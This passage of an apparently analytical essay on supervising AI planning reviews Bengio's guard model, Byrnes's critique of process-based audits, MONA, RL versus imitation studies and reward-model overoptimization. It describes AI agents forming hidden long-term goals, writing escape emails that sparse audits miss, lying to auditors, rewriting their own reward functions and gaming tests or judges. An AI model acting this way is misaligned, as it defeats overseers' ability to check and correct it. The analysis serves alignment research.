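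The component that judges plans has less need to learn on the job. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and estimates probabilities but doesn't pursue goals. One of its uses would be as a guard over an agent. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the chance that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and block the action if the chance is too high. When the estimate itself is uncertain, they would be more cautious, which one could write as

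$$\hat P(\text{violation}\mid a) + \text{margin for error} < \tau.$$

With a limit $\tau$ of 1%, an order for lasers with an estimated risk of 0.4% would pass if the margin were 0.3 percentage points and fail if it were 2. Long projects need a very low limit, because if each of 1,000 steps carries an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is 63%.

Training would change only the guard's parameters, using a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world. The guard would keep no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues note that feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question would turn it into an agent. A scaffold is designed to do this with its planner. By their standard, a frozen model in a loop is already an agent, and the guard should stay outside the loop.

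In the short term, they would finetune existing language models as guards. Eventually, they want to train a system from scratch to explain human writing instead of imitating it. It would treat a supplier's claim that a laser is eye-safe as something the supplier wrote, and separately estimate whether it is true. They don't promise that such a guard could stop a powerful agent that hides its goals, and they suspect that strong guarantees would also require limits on how developers build the agent.

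### Will agents trained to act win anyway?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour systems trained by RL to act, rather than "tool AIs", which only inform people. Part of the argument is that waiting for human approval limits speed. If approval takes up a share $s$ of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most $1/s$ times faster. When approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the pace. Gwern also says that in chess played by teams of people and programs, victories increasingly came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes from around 2007.

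Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to try next learns more than one given a fixed set of data. AlphaGo became as good as a professional by predicting human moves and surpassed people by playing against itself. An agent can also always choose to only answer questions, so one with enough experience to know when to do that should never be worse than a tool.

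Supporters of scaffolds have several answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect customers to prefer agents they can understand and instruct in English. They concede that RL may have the advantage where a task requires practical skill or experimentation, and suggest adding RL modules for those narrow jobs. Bengio and colleagues respond more directly to the point about learning. Their system would propose the experiments expected to most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and people would carry them out. This would keep much of the benefit of letting the system choose its own data, but people would still limit how fast the experiments were done.

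Developments in training support Gwern's view. Liu and colleagues call RL a dominant method for training models after pretraining, and Chen and colleagues credit it with much of the shift to coding agents. Developers still use scaffolds, but the model inside is now usually trained with RL.

The program can still restrict what such a model may do, hold its plans for approval and erase its memory. An independent guard is just as useful as before. The written goal is a less reliable guide to behaviour, because RL may have given the model habits that no prompt mentions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one small model gave in to wrong tests 229 times before RL training and 855 times after it. Adding examples of misleading feedback to the training reduced the number to 85. A scaffold built around any of these three versions could have the same code and memory file.

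The weights also stay frozen only until the developer trains the next version. McKee-Reid and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o mini on high-scoring attempts that the model found through reflection. In two of three runs, the finetuned model occasionally rewrote its own reward function on a task it had never trained on. This never happened when the training examples came from single attempts. A company that trains its next model on its agents' successful logs could therefore put tricks the old model found in context into the new model's weights.

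## The view that supervision fails when reinforcement learning supplies the planning

Byrnes worries about an AI that gets its planning ability from reinforcement learning rather than from imitation. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, he argues that auditing such an AI's proposed steps wouldn't prevent it from forming dangerous long-term goals. He adds that if the audits did work as intended, the AI could hardly get anything done.

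### An AI that plans by predicting reward

This kind of AI is called model-based actor-critic RL. The AI has a world model, which predicts the results of an action, and a planner (the actor), which uses the world model to build possible plans. A value function (the critic) estimates the reward each plan would bring, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest estimate. Byrnes expects future AI to be more like MuZero than like language models, and he puts human learning in the same broad category. Someone choosing dinner, for instance, imagines a few meals and picks the most appealing one before tasting any.

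The value function learns from experience. In Karnofsky's scheme, the only reward is the audit score $R$, and each update covers only the thinking since the previous step. Write $h_t$ for the AI's state after its $t$-th thought and $V(h_t)$ for the score it then expects. A standard learning rule moves each estimate a little towards the next one:

$$V(h_t)\leftarrow V(h_t)+\alpha\,\big[V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)\big],$$

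with $R$ in place of $V(h_{t+1})$ at the last thought. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the AI expected 0.5 but the auditor gave 0.8, the estimate rises to 0.53. After many audits, the AI can tell early on which lines of thought tend to end in a step the auditor likes.

The AI uses its value function $V$, rather than the auditor's judgment, to choose a plan. The two should roughly agree on familiar plans, but for a plan unlike any the AI has tried, $V$ is a guess at how the auditor would judge it.

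Reading human text wouldn't give this AI human goals. Byrnes explains why in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), with the example of a man who queues for a few minutes and gets ice cream. Someone watching him learns how to get ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. Most people also have social instincts that make them want to fit in, and Byrnes thinks an AI would lack these unless someone worked out how to build them in. An RL agent that had read every email engineers ever sent to suppliers would know how suppliers react, and could use that knowledge for its own purposes. A pretrained language model is different because training turns the text it observes directly into its behaviour.

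### How audits could teach long-term goals

Suppose the AI thinks for five hours before it proposes step 1.1 of the lidar project. It will probably score better if it breaks the problem into subgoals, invents better ways to brainstorm, notices what it is confused about, and imagines how the auditor would react to different proposals. Training therefore rewards these habits, and Byrnes thinks they include most or all of the abilities an AI would need to plan an escape.

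Byrnes doesn't think the AI's lack of practice at planning outside its box would be a natural barrier to such planning. He offers an analogy, though he isn't sure it helps. If people were living in a simulation, nobody would have been rewarded for influencing the world outside it, yet some people think about how they might.

An AI that can plan an escape also needs a motive to escape. The AI can predict an audit better if it can predict what the auditor expects to happen, and those expectations are related to what will actually happen. The AI's own forecasts therefore help it predict its scores. Byrnes concludes that the AI will probably come to prefer some futures to others, in addition to preferring good audits.

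A small calculation shows why the audits might not reveal this. Let $q$ be how good a step will look to the auditor, and let $f$ be how good a future the AI expects from it. Suppose that

$$V=(1-w)\,q+w f.$$

If $q$ and $f$ are equal for every step in training, any value of $w$ predicts the audits equally well. An ordinary step with $q=f=0.8$ gets 0.8 whatever $w$ is. Suppose the AI then thinks of an email that would start an escape. The auditor would give the email 0.1, but the email leads to a future that the AI rates at 3. An AI with $w=0$ values the email at 0.1 and discards it, while an AI with $w=0.5$ values it at 1.55 and sends it. Byrnes thinks this kind of learning is "finders keepers", meaning that the AI tends to keep the first adequate value function it finds.

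Byrnes accepts that, if developers set the scheme up properly, an AI that accepted a worse audit now for the sake of the future would lose reward, and training would correct it. But he expects such sacrifices to be rare at first. Caring about how the lidar project turns out usually helps an AI propose steps the auditor likes, so the audits reinforce the caring. The conflict appears only when the AI thinks of a very unfamiliar plan, and a capable planner can succeed with such a plan on the first try, as people have with a moon landing and with palace coups. The AI might have escaped by the time it received a low score.

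*Foom & Doom 2* narrows this argument. If an AI keeps learning while it works, a bad action normally brings a low reward, which corrects the value function before the next action. Byrnes therefore thinks goal misgeneralisation matters in only two situations. In the first, the AI takes an irreversible action, such as permanently changing its own reward function. In the second, it deliberately avoids an experience that would change its goals, much as a person might refuse an addictive drug for fear of wanting more.

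*RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), also by Byrnes, gives an example that involves both. In most designs, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered doesn't affect what the AI currently wants. A sufficiently self-aware AI that has never met a safety inspector might therefore delete the penalty for bribing one before that penalty ever applied.

The fraction of steps that auditors read makes a large difference. If they read one step in a hundred, an email that starts an escape has a 99% chance of going out unread. If they read every step, the AI would have to write an email whose purpose they couldn't recognize.

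Byrnes would rather deal with the AI's motives directly. One alternative he considers is to predict which concepts the AI will learn first and arrange its training so that it finds the intended goal before any substitute. He thinks this might work, but it relies on a lot of armchair speculation, and he wants a strong reason to believe that the AI won't want to kill him. One of the research directions he finds most promising is to work out how human social instincts produce concern for others and build something similar into an AI. He doesn't see how supervising plans would make this easier.

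### What it would cost if it worked

The other half of Byrnes's case concerns the alignment tax. Here, that is how much less capable a company's AI would be if its engineers had to use this kind of supervision than if they could build the most powerful AI possible. Byrnes thought there might be no loss in 2023, because AIs then weren't very good at figuring things out. For an AI powerful enough to transform the world, he expects a very large loss, and possibly an AI that can't do anything significant.

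Here Byrnes assumes that no misgeneralisation occurs, so the AI cares only about how its next step would look in an audit. Such an AI is much stranger than an employee who doesn't care about the company. Even a lazy or corrupt employee knows that somebody will read the email they are writing and that they will see their boss next week. Byrnes's AI writes every email as though it will never be sent and nothing will follow except the boss's judgement of it.

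Suppose this AI is designing an aeroplane and could email a bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The question may be exactly what the project needs, but the auditor hasn't spent months on the design and may not see why this detail matters more than hundreds of others. The AI may know why, but it doesn't care whether the aeroplane flies. Training won't teach it to send the useful email unless an audit could pick that email out of perhaps a thousand or a million similar ones.

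Suppose that one email in a thousand is useful, and that the auditor gives the top score to the useful email and to 5% of the others. About 50 useless emails then tie with the useful one, so an AI that picked at random from these top-scoring emails would send the useful one about 2% of the time. A better-informed auditor could tell them apart, but Byrnes thinks that learning enough to do so would mean redoing much of the project.

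Byrnes makes the same objection in *Foom & Doom 2* to using a weaker, trusted AI as the auditor. If the stronger AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, each decision builds on everything it has learned, so checking 0.1% of its decisions would be hardly any easier than checking them all. The weaker AI would also have to learn the stronger one's new ideas to judge them, and Byrnes would gradually stop trusting it as it did.

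Audits also make it hard for the AI to get information it needs. In another of his examples, the lidar AI reports that it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. It may be lying and already know the answer, because training favours whichever proposal scores best, honest or not. The auditor can consider whether she would be unsure in its place, but the AI may have learned things during the project that she hasn't, and she has life experience that it lacks. Without a way to read the AI's knowledge directly, training can only encourage requests that look informative to the auditor.

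Finally, the AI would never act for reasons people can't follow, so it would not produce anything like AlphaGo's 37th move. Byrnes expects long audits with AI help to reduce this loss but not eliminate it. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and wonders about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that would mean nothing to its supervisor. A commenter answered that the AI must have built such a concept out of others, and that developers could reward it for explaining the concept until the supervisor understood. This would help with ideas that break down into familiar ones, though explaining a whole new field could take a very long time.

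The cost argument applies in full only if the AI doesn't care about the project at all. A model that learned from engineers' writing might ask about the steel because engineers do, even if no auditor could tell why it mattered. An RL agent that had come to care about the project's future would ask too. The safety and cost arguments therefore can't both apply in full to the same AI, because Byrnes expects the AI to care about the future in the first and assumes that it doesn't in the second.

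I don't think this makes his position inconsistent. It presents developers with a dilemma, because caring about results would make an AI good at long projects but could also lead it to resist people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes similarly says that preferences about how the world turns out make an AI both powerful and dangerous. He also thinks an AI could combine such preferences with others. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, may apply all their intelligence to being one. If he's right, an AI could care enough about a project to do it well and still care how it gets there, but nobody knows how to train such an AI by RL.

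### Karnofsky and the MONA researchers

Karnofsky agrees that an AI trained on audits could learn an unintended goal and reason its way to something harmful, but he thinks this is "noticeably less likely" than harm from training that rewards an AI for pursuing unintended results. He also gives significant weight to a future in which the problem Byrnes describes doesn't appear, even though nobody finds a good way to train an AI's motives directly.

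He also suggested that if an AI mistook some substitute for the intended goal, it might matter less under process-based supervision. Byrnes agreed that this was possible, but said it would only show that outcome-based supervision is even worse.

Karnofsky and Byrnes are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky compares the scheme with what developers might otherwise do, and he seems to have the better case there, since the scheme removes one way of teaching an AI to seek power. Byrnes wants a strong reason to expect safety, which a comparison can't give him. Neither offers an experiment that tests whether an AI trained only on audits forms long-term goals.

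Byrnes discussed the idea with Shah in early 2025, after MONA appeared. He was confused because the MONA paper distinguished its method from "process supervision", his name for what seemed to be the same method. He suggested that earlier papers using that name were mainly about improving performance, and that some of their methods still passed rewards back to previous steps. Shah agreed. He had forgotten Byrnes's post when the team published, and came across it again the next day. He said the team had wanted to state the idea more rigorously, make clear where its safety benefits came from and test it.

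The exchange clarified the idea, but Byrnes didn't press his objections and Shah didn't answer them. The MONA team had already conceded much of what Byrnes says about hidden goals and lost strategies, though they think the loss is worth accepting for AIs far more capable than people.

They also allow much more thorough audits than the bolt example suggests. An overseer could spend thousands of hours researching the consequences of one action, or ask the agent to explain why the action would help. The agent could then use strategies that no person would have thought of, as long as it could explain them. This is reasonable for a few important decisions, but a company couldn't do it for every email in a six-month project. It also depends on honest explanations, and Byrnes doesn't expect the agent to give them where auditors can't check.

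### How far the argument applies to language models

Byrnes concedes that the scheme solves the narrow problem Karnofsky set for it, and worries that his complaints have good answers he didn't try hard enough to find. His largest concession is that someone who expects a different kind of AI may reach a different conclusion. In later writing, he explains where he thinks language models fit.

*Foom & Doom 2* expresses little concern about the language models of the time because imitation supplied most of their ability. People who write kindly are usually not hiding a plan to betray the reader, so a model that imitates them probably isn't either. Training on human ratings then removes a lot of rude or incoherent behaviour. This training can't distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that precedes a betrayal, but pretraining has already made lasting kindness much more common.

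RL on tasks with automatic checks changes this, because it rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes expects this training to make ruthless behaviour more common, though how much depends on how well developers design the tasks. He doesn't know whether they could eliminate the effect. He argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that imitation still matters more than RL, so he leaves language models out of his FAQ on RL.

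He expects much worse from an AI without that human starting point. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that, unless researchers invent new techniques, a superintelligent AI will lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefits it. The FAQ applies this to a supervisor who rewards an AI by pressing an "approve" button. Such an AI might keep the button pressed by being helpful, or by kidnapping the supervisor's children.

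Karnofsky's rule would prevent training from reinforcing a kidnapping. But if the AI has learned to want the button pressed, its value function might still favour a kidnapping the first time the AI thought of one.

Byrnes predicts milder failures when the AI is a language model. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), he argues that different training signals produce different kinds of bad behaviour. Human approval tends to produce flattery, and automatic checks ruthless literalism. Approval from another language model teaches a model to trick that judge, especially on tasks too hard for the judge to follow. He doesn't particularly expect literalism with such a judge, because it can roughly understand what its instructions mean. He warns that he relies on other people's reports and that language models aren't his main field.

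If he is right, a language model trained by RL on an AI overseer's verdicts would be most likely to mislead that overseer about the most difficult plans. This would be a serious weakness in the supervision, but a much smaller problem than the planned escape he fears from an AI built entirely on RL.

Byrnes has also become more interested in approval itself. His 2026 post on approval-directed agents rejects the methods Christiano proposed for building them but suggests the basic idea may be worth rescuing. A capable AI would consider far too many plans for a person to judge each one, so it would need some learned stand-in for the supervisor within its planning. Byrnes thinks human pride works a little like this. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest and enjoy the praise later. But while considering the trick, Alex imagines what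 Hugh would think of it, and the plan loses its appeal.

In Karnofsky's scheme, the overseer gives approval only after the AI has finished thinking. Alex imagines Hugh judging each plan as it comes up, including plans to deceive the real Hugh. Byrnes takes the fact that some people's minds work this way as evidence that a powerful mind can, but he says he doesn't know how to turn it into a safe AI. One commenter pointed out that if the imagined approval drifts from what is actually good, no feedback will correct it.

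## How much of today's agents' ability comes from reinforcement learning

Byrnes exempts language models from his worst predictions because he thinks imitation still supplies most of their ability. If he is right, and RL mostly makes a model do more reliably what it could already do after pretraining, its plans should resemble those people write. An overseer could then judge a lidar plan much as an engineer judges a colleague's. If RL creates new strategies, the plan may have no human precedent, and the overseer could no longer judge it that way.

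### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually study this by giving the model as it was before RL, called the base model, many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$, the score shows how many problems the model can solve at all, provided that something can recognize the right answer.

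Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each try. With 256 tries, its chance of solving the problem at least once is $1-0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%. Suppose RL then produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. This model scores 60% however many tries it gets. RL has made the model thirty times as accurate on a single try, but the base model solves more problems when both get at least 46 tries.

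### Mathematics and code

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared base and RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and of Llama 3.1 8B on six maths benchmarks. They also tested coding and visual problems, where the starting models had already had some finetuning. The RL rewarded answers that passed an automatic check. The RL-trained models did better at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at $k=128$.

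Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 school maths problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also reported that the base model would readily have produced the RL-trained model's answers, but checked this on only two problems. A model finetuned on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base at every $k$, so imitating the stronger model added something that RL had not.

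Others have since found the same crossing in 7-billion-parameter models. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (*The Best of N Worlds*, 2025) trained a coding model, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026) trained a maths model.

| Test | One try, before RL | One try, after RL | Many tries, before RL | Many tries, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
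| CodeContests, up to 128 tries (Bagirov and colleagues) | 21.1% | 25.7% | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| MATH-500, up to 256 tries (Chen and colleagues) | 64.5% | 77.5% | 96.2% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, up to 256 tries (Chen and colleagues) | 7.4% | 10.8% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

Some of RL's gain on the first try is only better presentation. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that RL had mainly strengthened features for step breaks and answer formatting in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they strengthened the same features in the base model by hand, they recovered about 80% of RL's gain. In a related model, the base version at first got 29 problems wrong that the RL-trained version got right, but it solved all 29 within 64 tries. Longer training did add some real skill, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when the researchers ignored formatting.

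RL can also lose solutions that the base model finds only rarely. Training compares attempts in groups, which are often small. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calculates that if one attempt in a hundred is correct, 92.3% of groups of eight contain no success. Every attempt in such a group earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing directly from it. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the shared weights, and the rare solution may disappear before RL rewards it.

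### Evidence that RL adds something new

A model can learn to solve new problems during RL even if the total number it can solve falls. Chen and colleagues found that some problems their base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during ordinary RL, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. However, 256 straight failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail that many times in a row 77% of the time.

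Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a much larger gain by finetuning each model on a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability before using RL. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The models first learned the new methods by imitating the worked solutions, and RL then made their use of those methods reliable.

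The strongest evidence that RL can produce new strategies comes from an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew everything in its training data. They then trained it with RL, rewarding it for reducing a long string to the right letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more text than the model could write, so the model needed shortcuts.

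The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries each. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries. It had learned to combine rules into one step. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" straight into "a". These combined steps overtook single-rule steps only after about 12,500 training updates. A model that only imitated its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then stalled, partly because it also copied invalid steps in those attempts.

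The researchers report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. They also cite ProRL, a 2025 study that argues that prolonged RL can teach a model to solve some problems that its base model did not solve even with extensive sampling.

Studies of models' internals disagree too. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 reasoning features that RL appears to create, and others that it only amplifies.

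My best reading of the maths and coding results is that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable, but also produces some new combinations of familiar steps. Even if these combinations are rare, they matter for supervision, because compressing several steps into one makes the result harder to check. A person overseeing a lidar project also has no complete list of rules to check it against.

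### Agents that act over many steps

An agent can use what it learns from one action to choose the next, so a single attempt can reach answers that many separate guesses would miss. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent first has to find out who the director is.

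On 100 questions of this kind, the base model solved 77 within 64 attempts and the RL-trained model solved 81. It solved five that the base model didn't, and missed one that the base model solved. RL made the agent slightly worse on the first try, at 33.5% against 36.3%. The researchers call the gain within 64 attempts a genuine expansion of ability, but a split of five to one is weak evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which the training didn't include, each model solved three that the other didn't.

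The comparison with imitation is firmer. A model finetuned on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems solved only 73 of the questions. The RL-trained model solved all but one of those 73, plus nine others.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger gains on four kinds of task, including coding and database queries. Their RL-trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew, but their individual steps were no better. Given the same situation, a 4-billion-parameter model chose a better next step after RL than before it in only 46.8% of cases on a coding task and 42.8% on a navigation puzzle.

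The RL-trained model's advantage over the base model appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong step, the RL-trained model made the better next move about two-thirds of the time. It went on to finish 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. With few turns available, the advantage shrank, and the base model sometimes did better.

A plan can be new even though every step in it is familiar. Suppose a project needs 20 steps, and the base model would choose each correct step with probability 0.5. It would complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. If RL raises each probability to 0.95, the model completes it 36% of the time. An overseer who judges one step at a time would see only steps that the base model might have proposed, and could miss that the base model would almost never have carried out the whole plan.

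Zhu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. The RL-trained agent's individual actions were nearly as plausible under the base model as the base model's own, but the RL-trained model assigned whole successful attempts a far higher probability than the base model did. Part of that difference may come from wording, since the calculation includes every token of the agent's reasoning.

The findings are also relevant to where to put a gate. An agent that is good at recovering from errors may do well when it can undo its actions. That skill helps little with an irreversible step, such as sending a supplier a binding order, where an overseer most needs the first proposal to be good.

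### Starting with reward instead of human text

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that the usual order of training limits what RL can discover, because a model that first learns to predict human text may settle into shallow patterns that later RL can't undo. They propose starting with RL on artificial tasks that use a small vocabulary, then transferring the reasoning skill to language. They concede that RL from scratch on natural language is infeasible because random text almost never earns a reward.

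Han and colleagues' main experiment used Go on a 9×9 board. One program learned from reward alone. Others first imitated games by the top 100 players, then used RL with a penalty for moving too far from what they had learned. The penalty used KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The program trained on reward alone won 66% of its games against a rival with a mild penalty and 92% against one with a stricter penalty. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same best strategy.

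The result illustrates the trade-off in plan supervision, because keeping a player close to human examples made it more predictable in one sense but also made it win fewer games. Go has exact rules and a winner that can be determined automatically, so we can infer little from the experiment about how much performance the same constraint would sacrifice in engineering. If developers adopted reward-based pretraining for general agents, they would lose the human starting point that makes Byrnes less worried about language models.

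### What companies disclose about computing power

DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 model took about 2.66 million GPU hours, and that the further work to produce its R1 reasoning models, mostly RL, took about 147,000, or about 5.5% as many. By contrast, xAI said in July 2025 that it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 doesn't break down computing power by stage of training. Poolside's figure of 30 trillion pretraining tokens doesn't show RL's share either, because a token count doesn't measure the work of generating and scoring attempts during RL.

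RL's share of training compute doesn't measure its share of an agent's ability. Learning concepts in pretraining may take a lot of compute, while a little RL can then greatly change how the model uses them. Du and colleagues found that 86% of the strengthening of features happened within the first 50 training steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. The new shortcuts in the artificial language also appeared late. More RL training could therefore produce more new strategies than these mostly small experiments suggest. Outsiders can't easily run the same comparison on a leading commercial agent, because they would need access to its base model.

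### Is less RL safer at equal ability?

In a forum debate about whether developers should avoid reinforcement learning (RL), some participants thought that if two AIs were equally good at planning lidar projects, the one that needed less RL to get there would probably be safer. One reason is that RL has to explore when nobody knows the right output, which makes the result harder to predict than a continuation of human text.

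Another participant answered that the name of the method matters less than how much freedom training gives the AI in how it reaches its goal. For example, a two-legged robot might be trained to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. If it earns a reward only at the summit, it might walk there or exploit a fault in the simulator that throws it across the map. If training scores the position of every toe, far fewer solutions remain. Both methods are RL, and even next-token prediction can be written as RL by making the reward the log-probability of the correct token.

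On this argument, RL in practice constrains an AI's solutions more than it seems to. An AI starting from nothing would almost never reach the goal, so developers have to supply guidance, such as detailed rewards or a model that already understands the world. That guidance also narrows the range of likely solutions. The critics replied that a system can have enough guidance to learn and still surprise its makers. For example, nobody could predict MuZero's chess strategies by reading its code. The defender agreed, but pointed out that MuZero is confined to the game, while an open-ended agent that can model the whole world, including itself, has no such limit.

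The participants also discussed replacing RL with another way to reach the same ability. Finding one might show that developers understand the problem better, which would often make the result safer. But an untested substitute could be worse in ways that are hard to notice. And if developers train one AI by RL and then train a second to imitate it, the second is not obviously safer than the first.

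The risk of unintended strategies seems to depend more on how much freedom there is in how to get a result than on how much RL was used. MONA is a form of RL, but it removes the freedom to use an earlier step to set up a later reward. Choosing among scaffolds by their results uses no RL, yet it leaves plenty of room for a strategy nobody intended.

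## How the same overseer works as a label, a filter and a reward

In a 2023 online debate about language model agents, one participant argued that a lot of reward hacking would remain even if RL were banned. Developers could still search for plans that a model of the overseer scores highly, or train a model to predict which actions earn high scores and then take those actions. They could also sample many plans, finetune on the best-scored ones and repeat, a method called expert iteration. The participant thought RL on an overseer's advance judgements carried about the same risk as imitation and might produce a more useful AI. An opponent thought replacing imitation with the pursuit of approval was more likely to cause problems than building a bigger imitator.

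One way to examine this dispute is to keep a single imperfect overseer for the lidar project and change only how developers use its scores. They could use the scores as training labels, as a reward, or as a filter, where the planner drafts $n$ plans and only the one with the highest score is carried out (best-of-n). Each use moves the planner's output towards plans the overseer scores highly, including those it overrates, so the effect of its mistakes depends heavily on how far the output moves.

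### How far the output moves

Researchers usually measure this distance with KL divergence. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the original planner produces plan $y$, and $\pi(y)$ for the probability after selection or training. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where the logarithm is natural and the unit is the nat.

If the overseer approves a share $q$ of all plans and the developers keep only those, each kept plan becomes $1/q$ times as common, so the divergence is $\log(1/q)$. In the earlier example, one step in ten was bad and the overseer passed 90% of good steps and 20% of bad ones, so it approved 83% of all steps. A model that perfectly imitated the approved steps would diverge from the original by only 0.19 nats.

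For best-of-n, let $u$ be the share of the original planner's plans that score lower than a given plan. If no two plans tie, the winner of $n$ has probability density $nu^{n-1}$, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing from 16 plans moves the output by 1.84 nats, and choosing from 1,000 moves it by 5.91. Beyond the first few plans, each additional nat requires nearly three times as many.

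Expert iteration can select as hard as best-of-n with far fewer drafts. Suppose the developers keep the top tenth of the plans, finetune the planner until it imitates them perfectly, and do this five times. Each round adds $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, of KL divergence from the original planner, for a total of 11.5. Best-of-n would need about 270,000 drafts per plan to move that far, while each round of expert iteration needs only ten drafts for every plan it keeps. Real imitation is imperfect, but the calculation supports the point that a developer can select very hard for an overseer's approval without using RL.

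### When higher scores stop meaning better plans

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured how this selection affects real quality. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as the imperfect overseers. They then optimized GPT-3 models against these overseers, by best-of-n or by RL.

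The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the overseer's score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the curves that fitted the true score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ the damage from the overseer's errors. Both differ between the two methods and can depend on the overseer. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using at most 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

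With invented coefficients of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, quality on the best-of-n curve peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 drafts. The whole gain disappears at 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion drafts, so the compute needed protects a filter from its worst outcome. This protection is much weaker with a poor overseer. If $\beta=0.5$, quality would peak at about six drafts, and with about 150 the chosen plan would be no better on average than one picked at random.

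Nothing similar slows RL's divergence from the original model, which Gao and colleagues found grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But RL needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce either the gain or the damage, apparently because much of the change it made was unrelated to the score. They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the methods.

At equal overseer scores, the methods' results were much more alike. RL's true score lagged at first but reached a higher peak. On this evidence, a reward isn't obviously more corrupting than a filter for the same rise in the overseer's score. RL is more dangerous because developers can easily use it to push that score much further.

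The usual safeguard is to charge the planner for moving away from its starting point. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

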